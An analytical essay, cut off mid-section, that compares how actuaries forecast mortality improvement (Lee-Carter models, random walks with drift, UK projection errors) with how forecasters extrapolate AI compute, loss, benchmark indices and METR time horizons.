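# Lessons from mortality improvement forecasting for extrapolating AI scaling curves

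## What mortality forecasters and AI forecasters extrapolate

Mortality forecasters project future death rates. Governments use these projections to plan state pensions, and actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, use them to work out how much money those institutions must hold. Death rates in rich countries have fallen for generations, and most forecasters estimate how fast they have fallen and extend that trend into the future. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have recently started doing much the same. They draw a line through the computing power, prediction errors or test scores of successive AI models and extend it to predict the values two or five years ahead.

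Mortality forecasters have had far longer to learn how such extrapolations go wrong, and they have changed their methods as a result. Whether AI forecasters can use the same changes depends on how similar the two kinds of trend are.

### Death rates and life expectancy

A death rate is the share of a group of people who die within a year. Mortality improvement is the percentage fall in that rate from one year to the next. The Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), whose projection model most British pension actuaries know, gives the example of men aged 85. If 100 of every 1,000 die in one year and 98 of every 1,000 die in the next, the death rate falls from 10% to 9.8%. That fall of 0.2 percentage points is 2% of the original rate, so the improvement is 2%. When death rates rise, the improvement is negative.

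Suppose the 2% improvement repeats every year. After t years the rate is 10% × 0.98^t, or about 8.2% after ten years and 5% after 34. On an ordinary graph this makes a curve that flattens, because each year's 2% is taken from a smaller rate. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it makes a straight line. In *Global approaches to developing standard mortality tables*, Mosher reviewed practice in 40 jurisdictions for the OECD and found that eight of them fit a straight line to the logarithm of past death rates at each age and extend it. Six more use the Lee-Carter model or a variant of it, in which a single time index drives the rates at all ages.

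Life expectancy turns a set of death rates into an average lifespan, and statisticians calculate it in two ways. Period life expectancy applies one year's death rates to the whole of a person's remaining life. Cohort life expectancy allows for projected changes in those rates. For a 65-year-old in 2020, it combines the rate at age 65 in 2020 with the rate at 66 in 2021, at 67 in 2022 and so on, as the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains. The ONS's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) gives a woman aged 26 in 2026 another 58.0 years on the period measure and 62.6 on the cohort measure. The extra 4.6 years come entirely from projected improvements in death rates. For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, the gap at birth was around 8 to 10 years.

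A traditional pension fund needs the cohort figure because it promises each member an income until death. If members outlive the forecast, the fund must keep paying from money set aside for shorter lives. In the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report*, Oppers, Chikada and colleagues (2012) estimated the cost from the filings of large US pension plans between 1995 and 2007. A plan's assumed lifespans jumped whenever it adopted a newer mortality table, which let the economists separate the effect of longer lifespans on its liabilities from the effects of interest rates, benefits and membership. Each additional year of life after 63 raised total liabilities by about 3%. Three additional years would therefore add about 9%, and employers would need several times their usual annual contributions to cover the increase.

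### Compute, loss and benchmark scores

AI forecasters have no single quantity with the standing of the death rate. They work with three kinds.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the amount of training text. Leading developers now seldom publish either number. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, puts the model's training compute at around 10^27 FLOP, but this is speculation based on the company's overall supply of computing power, and the analyst found no reliable estimates for recent models. The compute of the largest models has tended to grow by a similar factor each year, so forecasters plot it on a logarithmic axis against the date, just as actuaries plot death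 rates.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers give the model text it was not trained on, and at each point it assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word or fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one quarter, the loss would be 1.39. When researchers plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, the result is roughly a straight line, and a scaling law is the formula they fit to it. The graph does not include dates, so a forecaster who wants the loss of a model in 2029 has to forecast the compute of 2029 first, and any error in that forecast carries over into the loss forecast.

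Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and scores on a single benchmark make a poor long-run series. Very weak models all score 0% and very strong ones all score 100%, so a benchmark can rank models only during the short time when they fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines around 40 benchmarks into one scale covering around 200 models. It gives each model a capability number, and each benchmark a difficulty number and a slope. An S-shaped curve converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score, and the fitting procedure finds the numbers that best reproduce the recorded scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Capability on this scale has no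 upper limit and looks roughly linear over time. In the paper's units, the best models gained about 0.6 a year, which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, uses human working time as its unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks about eight times each and fitted, for every agent, the curve

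p = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). The logarithm of the horizon rose in a roughly straight line against release date, and the horizon doubled every 207 days. Growth has since been faster. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November 2026 update that the best models can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

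A straight-line trend is easier to interpret for death rates than for AI capability, because a 2% improvement means 2% fewer deaths among the same number of people, whether the starting rate is 10% or 1%. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data may show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a version of this concern on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic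 axis. A steeper stretch in the trend could mean that AI progress sped up, or that the models were crossing an easy part of the scale.

### Decades of deaths, a few years of releases

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If 90% intervals contain only 60 of 100 outcomes, they are too narrow. To judge their own work, forecasters can also run a backtest, in which they fit a model to data up to a past date and score its forecasts against what followed.

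Backtests need a long record, and mortality forecasters have one. The CMI fits its latest model, CMI_2025, to the population of England and Wales for every calendar year from 1985 to 2025. The ONS starts its projections from 1975 and publishes life expectancies back to 1841. The CMI's 41 years of data contain more than 6,600 death rates, one for each year, sex and age from 20 to 100. The data are imperfect, since the CMI has to estimate the latest year's population itself and adjusts the official population figures at ages 85 and above. But a death in 1985 is the same kind of event as a death in 2025, and the record covers the whole population.

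The figure of 6,600 overstates how much data the mortality forecaster has. A harsh winter or an epidemic raises death rates at many ages together, so the data contain closer to 41 observations of the speed of the national trend. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models, spread unevenly over six years. The gap between the fields is therefore narrower than the raw counts suggest, but the time horizon series is still short. Because it begins in 2019, nobody can yet backtest a ten-year forecast on it.

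The AI observations also arrive irregularly, because each one depends on one of a few firms releasing a model and an evaluator having the staff to test it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a measurement. Coverage of tasks is also selective. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have concentrated their training. Another benchmark showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which train to work through a problem at length before answering, so a real change could easily have gone undetected.

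AI forecasters also have to replace their tests as models improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR released a larger set in January 2026, but the best models had nearly exhausted it by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR calls measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. It added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Each new set of tasks requires joining new measurements to old ones. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR did not retest any model from before 2023, so the full-length trend combines old and new measurements. This had no visible effect on the doubling time, which was 196 days with or without the new measurements. Actuaries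 have to deal with revised population estimates, but the event they measure, death, stays the same.

### What moves the two trends

Extrapolating a trend ignores its causes. Oppers and colleagues count this as a drawback in mortality forecasting, since the method takes no account of future medical breakthroughs or changes in behaviour. But a forecaster who models the causes must then forecast each of them. Extrapolation works reasonably well for national death rates, perhaps partly because so many things affect them (medicine, smoking, diet, income, infections) that few single events can change the overall trend.

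A single event can transform mortality in a narrower group. In the 1980s, investors began buying the life insurance policies of people dying of AIDS, paying cash upfront in return for the payout at death. Effective drug combinations arrived in the mid-1990s. Oppers and colleagues give a median survival of about 11 years after infection without treatment, compared with close to 50 years for someone treated from age 20. The investors had to keep paying premiums for people who were no longer close to death, and the market soon disappeared. A single cause can also shift death rates across a whole population. The CMI found that age-adjusted death rates in England and Wales were around 10% above their 2015–2019 average in 2020, the first year of the coronavirus pandemic. By 2025 they were 6% below it, although rates at ages 20 to 59 were still 2% above.

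AI progress looks more like the investors' position than the nation's. It depends heavily on how much a few companies spend on computing, which depends on what they earn and what others will lend or invest. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in 2026, and points out that more revenue means more money for compute. A smooth compute trend therefore results from a series of spending decisions. A few boards or a government could decide differently, whereas no small group seems able to halve the rate of mortality improvement by a similar decision.

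AI progress may also speed up further progress, because AI models now help to build their successors, whereas a fall in this year's death rate does little to speed up next year's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect from inside one company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. All of these values are above 1, which is the value a forecaster assumes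 by extending the older slope. Ho and colleagues think their capability scale could give early warning of an acceleration, because in simulated data they could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months. However, their simulations had a single abrupt change of pace, and they expect that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

Some of the actuaries' corrections should carry over to AI despite these differences, because they address the arithmetic of estimating a slope from a limited run of years, which is the same whatever the line measures. If anything, they should matter more for a series of only a dozen models. Other corrections rely on thousands of age-specific death rates, or on causes that change slowly, and AI forecasters may have no substitute for either. This division is an inference from how the two kinds of data behave, and it has to be made separately for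 each forecasting step.

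## The basic forecasting model in each field

In 1992, Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published what became the standard model for forecasting mortality. They had a table of American death rates with a row for each age group and a column for each year. Extending each row separately would have left them with about twenty trends to defend, so they reduced the table to a single yearly index and extended that. AI forecasters usually start from a single series and draw a line through it. Forecasters in both fields therefore extend one straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they differ in how they estimate its slope and in what they do when the latest observation is off the line.

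### From a table of death rates to one index

The Lee-Carter model is

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + e(x,t).

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t. The average log death rate at age x over the fitted years is a(x), so the a values describe the usual pattern of mortality by age. The index k(t) has one value per year and falls as mortality improves. The response of the rate at age x to a change in k depends on b(x), and e(x,t) is the error. If b(x) is 0.05 and k falls by 1, the death rate at age x falls by about 5%.

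Many sets of numbers would fit the table equally well. Doubling every b and halving every k leaves each product unchanged. Adding 3 to every k also makes no difference if each a(x) drops by 3 × b(x). Lee and Carter settled on one set by requiring the k values to sum to zero and the b values to sum to one. *Model confidence sets and forecast combination* (Shang and Haberman, 2018) uses the same constraints. *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method* (Girosi and King, 2007) instead makes the squares of the b values sum to one, which changes the units of k but not the forecasts.

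Ordinary regression cannot estimate the model because neither b nor k is known, so Lee and Carter used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique. The forecaster first subtracts each row's average, a(x), from that row. The technique then splits the remaining table into layers, each a column of age values multiplied by a row of year values, and ranks the layers by how much of the variation they account for. Lee and Carter kept only the top layer, whose column gives b and whose row gives k after rescaling to meet the constraints. For a table of 20 ages and 50 years, the top layer approximates 1,000 entries with 70 numbers.

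How much this loses depends on the population. Girosi and King found that the top layer accounted for 93% of the variation in death rates among American men and 94% among British men, but only 70% in Denmark and 57% in Iceland. It often accounted for much less of the variation in single causes of death, such as 38% for lung cancer among Swedish men.

Lee and Carter then adjusted each year's k so that the fitted rates gave the correct total number of deaths. Without this adjustment the total can be wrong, because the decomposition works on the logarithms of death rates and so gives ages with few deaths as much weight as ages with many. Girosi and King show that the adjustment can have two solutions, or none, when mortality is rising at some ages and falling at others. They leave it out because the forecasting method works without it.

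### The first and last years set the slope

To project the index, Lee and Carter tried several time series models and chose a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + u(t).

Each year the index moves by a fixed amount d, the drift, plus a random shock u(t). The natural estimate of d is the average of the past yearly changes. But adding up those changes, (k(2) − k(1)) + (k(3) − k(2)) + … + (k(T) − k(T−1)), cancels every value except the first and the last. What remains is

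d = (k(T) − k(1)) / (T − 1).

The estimated drift is the slope of the line between the first and last points, not the slope of a regression line (Nau, 2014, *Notes on the random walk model*). The years in between affect only the estimated size of the shocks.

Estimating the drift from only the first and last values makes sense if the index is a random walk. Shocks in a random walk are permanent, so the last value contains all of them, and the values in between hold no further information about the drift. The estimate goes wrong when a temporary shock makes an endpoint unusual. *Estimating the term structure of mortality* (Hári, De Waegenaere and colleagues, 2008) uses Dutch data from the 1850s to 2003, which include sharp peaks in 1918, from influenza, and in 1945, from the Hunger Winter famine. A line that starts or stops at one of those peaks has a very different slope from one that starts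 or stops a few years away. To address this, the paper lets the drift vary over time.

In *The Lee-Carter Model*, Rodríguez (2017) goes through the original American forecast, using death rates from 1933 to 1987. The mortality index has a drift of −0.365 a year, and its yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.652. It starts at −11.05 in 1989, and 61 years of drift bring it to −33.3 in 2050. Putting that value into the formula gives a death rate for every age, and those rates imply a life expectancy at birth of 84.3 years.

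The starting point can also bias the forecast. The random walk begins from the latest value of k, but a(x) is an average over more than fifty years, and by 1989 the actual pattern of mortality by age had moved away from that average. Rodríguez found that the resulting forecasts were somewhat too optimistic between ages 20 and 50. Replacing a(x) with the actual 1989 rates and restarting k from zero gave much better results. Lee and Carter had worried about giving so much weight to a single year, but eventually accepted the change.

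### A separate random walk for each age

The index turns out to matter less than it seems to. Girosi and King substituted the equation for k into the main formula and obtained

log m(x,t) = log m(x,t−1) + b(x) × d + shocks.

This is a random walk with drift for each age, with b(x) × d as the drift. A forecaster can estimate this drift directly from the first and last death rates at that age, without the decomposition or the index. Lee-Carter is a special case of this simpler model and differs only in the shocks it allows. The simpler model allows any pattern of shocks across ages, while Lee-Carter allows only shocks that move all ages together, in proportion to how fast each has been improving, and shocks that affect each age independently. Neither kind describes an event that affects only people in their twenties and thirties.

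If the Lee-Carter restriction is true, both methods are right on average and Lee-Carter probably uses the data more efficiently. If it is false, Lee-Carter is generally biased. For example, if death rates in one age group are unusually volatile, the decomposition gives that group too large a b, because it ranks layers by variation, whether from trend or noise. The forecast then has that group improving too fast. Girosi and King cite earlier work in which Lee-Carter did no better than the simple random walk in short-term forecasts for the United States, and they knew of no evidence either way for long-term forecasts.

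Both models have the same problem in long-range forecasts. Each age has its own constant rate of improvement, so the ratio between any two ages' death rates changes by a fixed percentage every year. If 40-year-olds die at twice the rate of 20-year-olds, and mortality falls by 2% a year at age 40 and 1% at age 20, the two rates are equal after about 68 years. From then on, the younger group has the higher death rate. Girosi and King's forecasts for New Zealand men contain this same reversal.

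They also proved that some distortion is inevitable. The model's value for each age, minus the average pattern a(x), is b(x) × k(t), so the difference between two neighbouring ages is a constant multiplied by k(t), and the sum of all the squared differences is a constant multiplied by k(t)². As k moves away from zero, the age pattern becomes more jagged without limit. This also happens if the forecaster runs the model backwards from 1950 to 1900, so the jaggedness comes from the formula, not the data. It may do little harm over ten or twenty years, but the forecaster needs some way to restrain it over the sixty or seventy years that a pension scheme has to consider for its youngest members.

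### Straight lines for compute and time horizons

The usual AI forecast has no table to reduce. For time horizons, Kwa and colleagues fitted

log h = c + g × (release date) + error,

where h is a model's time horizon, c sets the height of the line and g its slope. Least squares chooses the c and g that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The doubling time of 207 days is log 2 divided by g. Forecasters treat training compute in the same way, with the logarithm of FLOP on the left.

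Every model in the sample contributes to this slope, although those furthest from the average date count most. The mortality estimator would use only GPT-2, at two seconds in February 2019, and o3, at 110 minutes in April 2025. They are about 11.7 doublings apart, so the doubling time would be roughly 190 days. If o3's horizon had been measured at 55 minutes, the estimate would be about 210 days. That is a large change to come from one measurement, and single measurements in this series are unreliable because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI. Least squares is therefore a safer way to estimate the slope. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because an easy or hard set of tasks shifts the results for all models in the same direction.

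The straight line is still the standard form. METR kept it for *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, although it fit the data slightly less closely than before. Epoch AI found that two separate straight lines predicted recent data better than one on three of its four measures.

AI forecasters have something like the Lee-Carter table when they combine benchmarks. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on slope × (capability − difficulty). This expands to −slope × difficulty + slope × capability, which has the form a + b × k, with benchmarks in place of ages and models in place of years. The parallel is an inference from the algebra, but if it holds, Girosi and King's objection about shocks also applies to AI. Training concentrated on programming and mathematics raises some scores a lot and others hardly at all. With only one capability number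 per model, this uneven improvement is counted partly as general progress and partly as noise. The objection about long-range forecasts applies less well, because two benchmarks with different slopes can swap places, as ages do, but their scores cannot exceed 100% and so cannot drift apart forever.

### The formula for loss

Forecasts of loss use a different kind of formula. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described loss with simple power laws, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time the model or its training data grows tenfold. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor:

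L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text, counted in words or word fragments. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A and B set how large those penalties are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Because E never shrinks, the curve on logarithmic axes flattens as the loss approaches E, and it is straight only if E is subtracted first.

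Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Others have since refitted these numbers, and they were never meant to hold for every architecture and dataset. With the original values, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion word fragments has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger takes 100 times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81.

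By 2025 researchers mostly used the 2022 formula as a base to modify. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor et al., 2025) adds to it the proportions of different kinds of training text. *Farseer* (Li et al., 2025) drops the fixed β, so that the benefit of more data can depend on model size.

All of these formulas extrapolate over scale, not time, so predicting when a model will reach a loss of 1.81 requires a separate forecast of compute. The hundredfold increase in the example takes 3.3 years if compute grows fourfold a year and 6.6 years if it doubles each year.

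Extrapolating in scale does, however, have the advantage that developers can train as many small models as they can afford, at whatever sizes they choose, while an actuary has to wait a year for another year of data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 small models.

### Noise around a line, or shocks that add up

Least squares and the random walk give different forecasts because they treat deviations from the trend differently. With a fixed line, each observation is the line plus noise that does not carry over to the next year. If the latest value is above the line, the forecaster expects the next one to return to the line. A random walk forecast starts from the latest value, so anything that pushed the series up this year raises the forecast for every later year by the same amount.

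The difference grows with the length of the forecast. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise or of the yearly shock, and suppose for simplicity that the slope is known exactly. Around a fixed line, the error in a forecast h years ahead is one year's noise, so its variance is s² for any h. In a random walk, the error is the sum of h independent shocks. Their variances add, so the error has variance h × s² and standard deviation s × √h. That standard deviation is twice as large four years ahead as one year ahead, and three times as large nine years ahead. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models* derives both results and adds that most economists find the fixed-line intervals too optimistic.

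Suppose, for example, that the best AI time horizon in five successive years is 1, 4, 4, 8 and 64 minutes. These values are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 6 doublings above the first year's.

The endpoints give a drift of 6/4 = 1.5 doublings a year. Least squares gives a slope of 1.3, and the line stands at 5.2 in the fifth year, below the actual 6. (Had the second value been 2 minutes and not 4, the least-squares slope would have been 1.4, while the drift would still have been 1.5.) The leftover noise around the line has a standard deviation of 0.88. The yearly steps are 2, 0, 1 and 3, and their standard deviation is 1.29. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast:

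| Years ahead | Fixed line: forecast (95% interval) | Random walk: forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 (4.8 to 8.2) | 7.5 (5.0 to 10.0) |
| 4 | 10.4 (8.7 to 12.1) | 12.0 (6.9 to 17.1) |
| 9 | 16.9 (15.2 to 18.6) | 19.5 (11.9 to 27.1) |

Four years ahead, the fixed line predicts a horizon of about 23 hours, with an interval from 7 to 74 hours. The random walk predicts 68 hours, with an interval from 2 to about 2,300 hours, which is more than a working year. Both forecasts use the same five observations, which are too few to estimate either slope precisely, so the real intervals should be even wider.

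The choice between a random walk and noise around a fixed line matters just as much in the American mortality forecast. With yearly shocks of 0.652, the random walk's 95% interval for the index in 2050 is −33.3 plus or minus 10, which Rodríguez translates into a life expectancy between 80.7 and 87.7 years. If the same 0.652 had been noise around a fixed line, the interval would have been plus or minus 1.3. For the first 12 years of the forecast, the random walk's 95% interval includes the possibility of no improvement in mortality.

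### Which description fits the data

Mortality data do not settle whether deviations from the trend eventually fade. Callot, Haldrup and Kallestrup Lamb (2014), in *Deterministic and stochastic trends in the Lee-Carter mortality model*, fitted a fixed line to the logarithm of the death rate at each age in France, Japan and the United States from 1950 to 2010. The lines alone accounted for 90–95% of the variation. They then built an index from the remaining variation and measured how much of one year's deviation persisted a year later. The share ranged from about 90% to 99%, depending on the country and sex. Half of a deviation disappears in about six years at the bottom of that range and in nearly sixty at the top. Sixty-one years of data were too few to rule out a true random walk, in which the share is 100% and the deviation never fades.

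Callot and colleagues suspect that Lee-Carter makes the index look more like a random walk than it is, because it forces the steady trend and the temporary deviations to share b values. They recommend estimating a linear trend for each age and a separate index for the deviations. This model fitted better in all three countries, and the results suggest that Lee-Carter overstates future improvement at younger ages and understates it at older ones.

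Evidence from technology favours the random walk more clearly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data available at each date. On average, the random walk with drift was more accurate than a regression line, especially over short periods. Many of the records had only 15 or 20 points, too few to test the forecasts on any one technology, so the researchers pooled the errors across technologies. AI forecasters have series of about that length, which makes this study a closer precedent for them than a century of death rates. But the study covers costs, and time horizons may behave differently.

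For AI, whether a shock lasts probably depends on the quantity being forecast. A data centre built this year will still be there next year, so an unexpected jump in compute should last, as in a random walk. Each training run starts afresh, so bad luck in one should have little effect on the loss of the next, and noise around a curve seems the better description. Time horizons are subject to both kinds of shock. The effect of a lucky draw of tasks doesn't carry over to the next model, but the effect of a better training method does, because developers keep the method and their competitors copy it.

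For example, Kwa and colleagues (2025) extended their line and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The newest model at the time, o3, was well above the line. The line was the right place to start if o3's result was luck, but if the result reflected a lasting advance, the forecast should have started from o3's 110 minutes. With the same doubling time, that gives a date around the end of 2028, near the early end of their range. Growth has been faster since then, so even that date looks late.

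The Lee-Carter model allows for both kinds of error. Shang and Haberman give the variance of a forecast log death rate as b(x)² times the variance of the projected index, which grows every year, plus the variance of the leftover error e, which stays constant. An AI forecaster could use the same sum, with a growing part for lasting advances and a constant part for measurement error, though a dozen models may be too few to estimate the size of each.

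## How past forecasts compared with what happened

British official projections of life expectancy were too low for about thirty years, and those made since 2010 have been too high. The overestimates began soon after the projections had caught up with the faster improvement that earlier ones had missed. The record of AI forecasts covers only a couple of years, and most of the errors so far have been underestimates. Forecasters could respond by raising every AI forecast, but a similar adjustment to the British projections made since 2010 would have increased their errors.

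### Projections that were too low

The UK has published official population projections since 1955, normally every two years. The ONS (2025) compared those with starting years from 1971 to 2022 against what happened. Twenty years ahead, projected life expectancy at birth was on average 2.5 years too low for men and 1.5 years too low for women. Life expectancy for men in England and Wales rose by 6.2 years between 1980–82 and 2004–06 (Gallop, 2008, *Mortality Projections in the United Kingdom*), so the typical projection for men missed nearly half of a 20-year gain. The ONS averages leave out recent projections because 20 years have not yet passed since they were made.

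The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, also found that earlier official projections consistently underestimated the rise in longevity. Its paper, *The evolution of population projections since 1955*, cites a 2007 review by Shaw, *Fifty years of United Kingdom national population projections*. The 1975-based projections underestimated the number of people aged 60 and over in 2011 by 2.6 million. All of those people were at least 24 in 1975, so errors in projecting births cannot explain the gap. The ONS's review of the projections after the 2011 census reached largely similar findings to the review after the 2001 census.

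Some of this error was hidden in the total population figures. By 2013, the 1975-based projections had included about 3 million too many births and almost 3 million too many deaths, which nearly cancelled out. Similarly, when an AI forecaster predicts capability from training compute, overestimating compute can hide an underestimate of how much capability each unit of compute produces.

The errors lasted partly because improvement kept speeding up while forecasters expected it to slow down. In Gallop's figures for men in England and Wales, death rates fell by 0.5% a year in 1961–71, 1.2% in 1971–81, 1.8% in 1981–91 and 2.3% in 1991–2004. Official forecasters in many countries still assume that improvement will slow, because they expect the medical and environmental gains of the twentieth century to be hard to repeat. Official statisticians are also slow to adopt a new trend. The ONS, for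 example, says of migration that a trend has to appear in the data for several years before it can support an assumption.

The CMI's projections for pensioners and annuity buyers were also too low in the 1990s. Gallop suspects that some of this error arose because insurers had begun to sell separate annuities to people in poor health, which left healthier customers in the ordinary market.

*A new method of projecting populations* cites Keilman's finding that official demographic forecasts in 14 European countries had become no more accurate over 25 years. That finding covers births and migration as well as deaths.

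### The same error without expert judgement

The Lee-Carter model does not assume a slowdown, but its forecasts were also too low. In *Stochastic frailty models for modeling and forecasting mortality*, Jarner (2014) fitted it to data from 1950–80, 1960–90, 1970–2000 and 1980–2010 to forecast the remaining life expectancy of American men aged 60. Each successive period gave a higher forecast. The first three forecasts could be compared with data up to 2010, and all three were below the actual figures.

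Lee-Carter extends the average improvement over the fitting period, which is below the current rate if improvement is accelerating. Suppose the annual rate of improvement rises by 0.05 percentage points every year, which is close to what men in England and Wales experienced between the 1960s and the 1990s. The average over a 30-year fitting period is then 0.75 points below the current rate, and the actual rate over the next 20 years averages 0.5 points above it. The forecast rate of improvement is too low by 1.25 points a year, so after 20 years the actual death rate is about 22% below the forecast. Fitting the model only to recent years would remove most of the 0.75-point gap, but the 0.5-point gap from future acceleration would remain. Jarner likewise notes that shorter fitting periods can improve the forecasts but cannot capture increases beyond those already seen.

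Jarner cites several studies, including Lee and Miller's 2001 evaluation of the Lee-Carter model, that show mortality improvement speeding up in several countries, especially at older ages. Some of them, including Lee and Miller's, suggest fitting the model to shorter periods. *Probabilistic mortality forecasting with varying age-specific survival improvements* warns that the model's fixed age pattern can also make forecasts systematically wrong, because the largest gains move to older ages over time. In Gallop's data, the fastest improvement among adults was at ages 40 to 49 in the 1970s, 50 to 59 in the 1980s and 60 to 69 from the early 1990s. A model fitted to the 1970s would have forecast that the largest gains would stay at ages 40 to 49.

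Jarner offers a reason for the acceleration. When death rates are high, frail people tend to die before reaching old age, so those who survive are unusually robust. As death rates fall, more frail people live to be old, which offsets part of the improvement in old-age mortality. This offset shrinks as survival becomes more common, so the measured improvement speeds up even if health improves at a constant rate among both frail and robust people. If this is right, the forecasts were too low for a reason that persisted for decades, and a forecaster in 2010 could reasonably have expected still faster improvement at old ages.

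### The slowdown after 2011

The UK's 2006-based projections moved a long way towards the faster trend. Gallop reports that they started with mortality improving by about 3.6% a year for men and 2.3% for women, and assumed that this rate would fall to 1.0% at most ages by 2031. The previous projections had assumed that people born around 1931, whose death rates had been falling unusually fast, would lose this advantage by 2029, but the new ones assumed they would keep it. For England and Wales, the new projections assumed an average improvement of 2.2% a year for both sexes over the next 23 years, compared with 2.1% for men and 1.4% for women over the previous 23.

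Improvement then slowed sharply. According to the CMI, it averaged more than 2% a year for most of 2002–2011 but about 0.5% a year in the five-year periods ending between 2015 and 2019. Improvement of 2.2% a year lowers death rates by 16% over eight years, compared with 4% at 0.5% a year. The projections were already too high before the pandemic temporarily reduced life expectancy.

The statisticians lowered their high assumptions gradually, as they had raised them. *Mortality insights December 2019*, from the Government Actuary's Department (GAD), shows projected life expectancies falling from one set of projections to the next after 2012. GAD's *2020-based population projections* lists further cuts of 0.2 to 0.5 years. According to the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, the ONS's 2012 projections had life expectancy rising by 0.18 years per calendar year up to 2047. The 2022-based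 set has it rising by 0.12, which the think tank still considers optimistic. The assumed long-run rate of mortality improvement changed least. GAD's *2022-based population projections* reports that the ONS lowered it from 1.2% a year to 1.1% after improvement had been below 1.2% for more than ten years.

The CMI's figures followed a similar path. It compares versions of its model by calculating cohort life expectancy at 65 on the same date, January 2025, with the same long-term improvement of 1.5% a year. On that basis, life expectancy fell in most versions after CMI_2015. Each new version usually projected less improvement than the last, which can happen even while death rates are falling. If every version had made full use of its data, the next revision should have been about as likely to go up as down. The run of cuts suggests that each update reflected only part of the slowdown, as expected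 from a model designed to smooth its data.

More recently the revisions have turned upwards, so an actuary who expected another cut based on the previous decade would have been wrong. CMI_2025 raised life expectancy at 65 by about eight weeks for men and six weeks for women. The CMI (2026) calls this a further rise and attributes it to low mortality in 2025, since the method had not changed from the year before.

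### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The most detailed scoring of recent AI forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026), which compared 18 months of predictions with what followed. The general public made the lowest forecasts, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but were still too low, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own formal forecasts were for LEAP, a panel Todd joined in August 2025.

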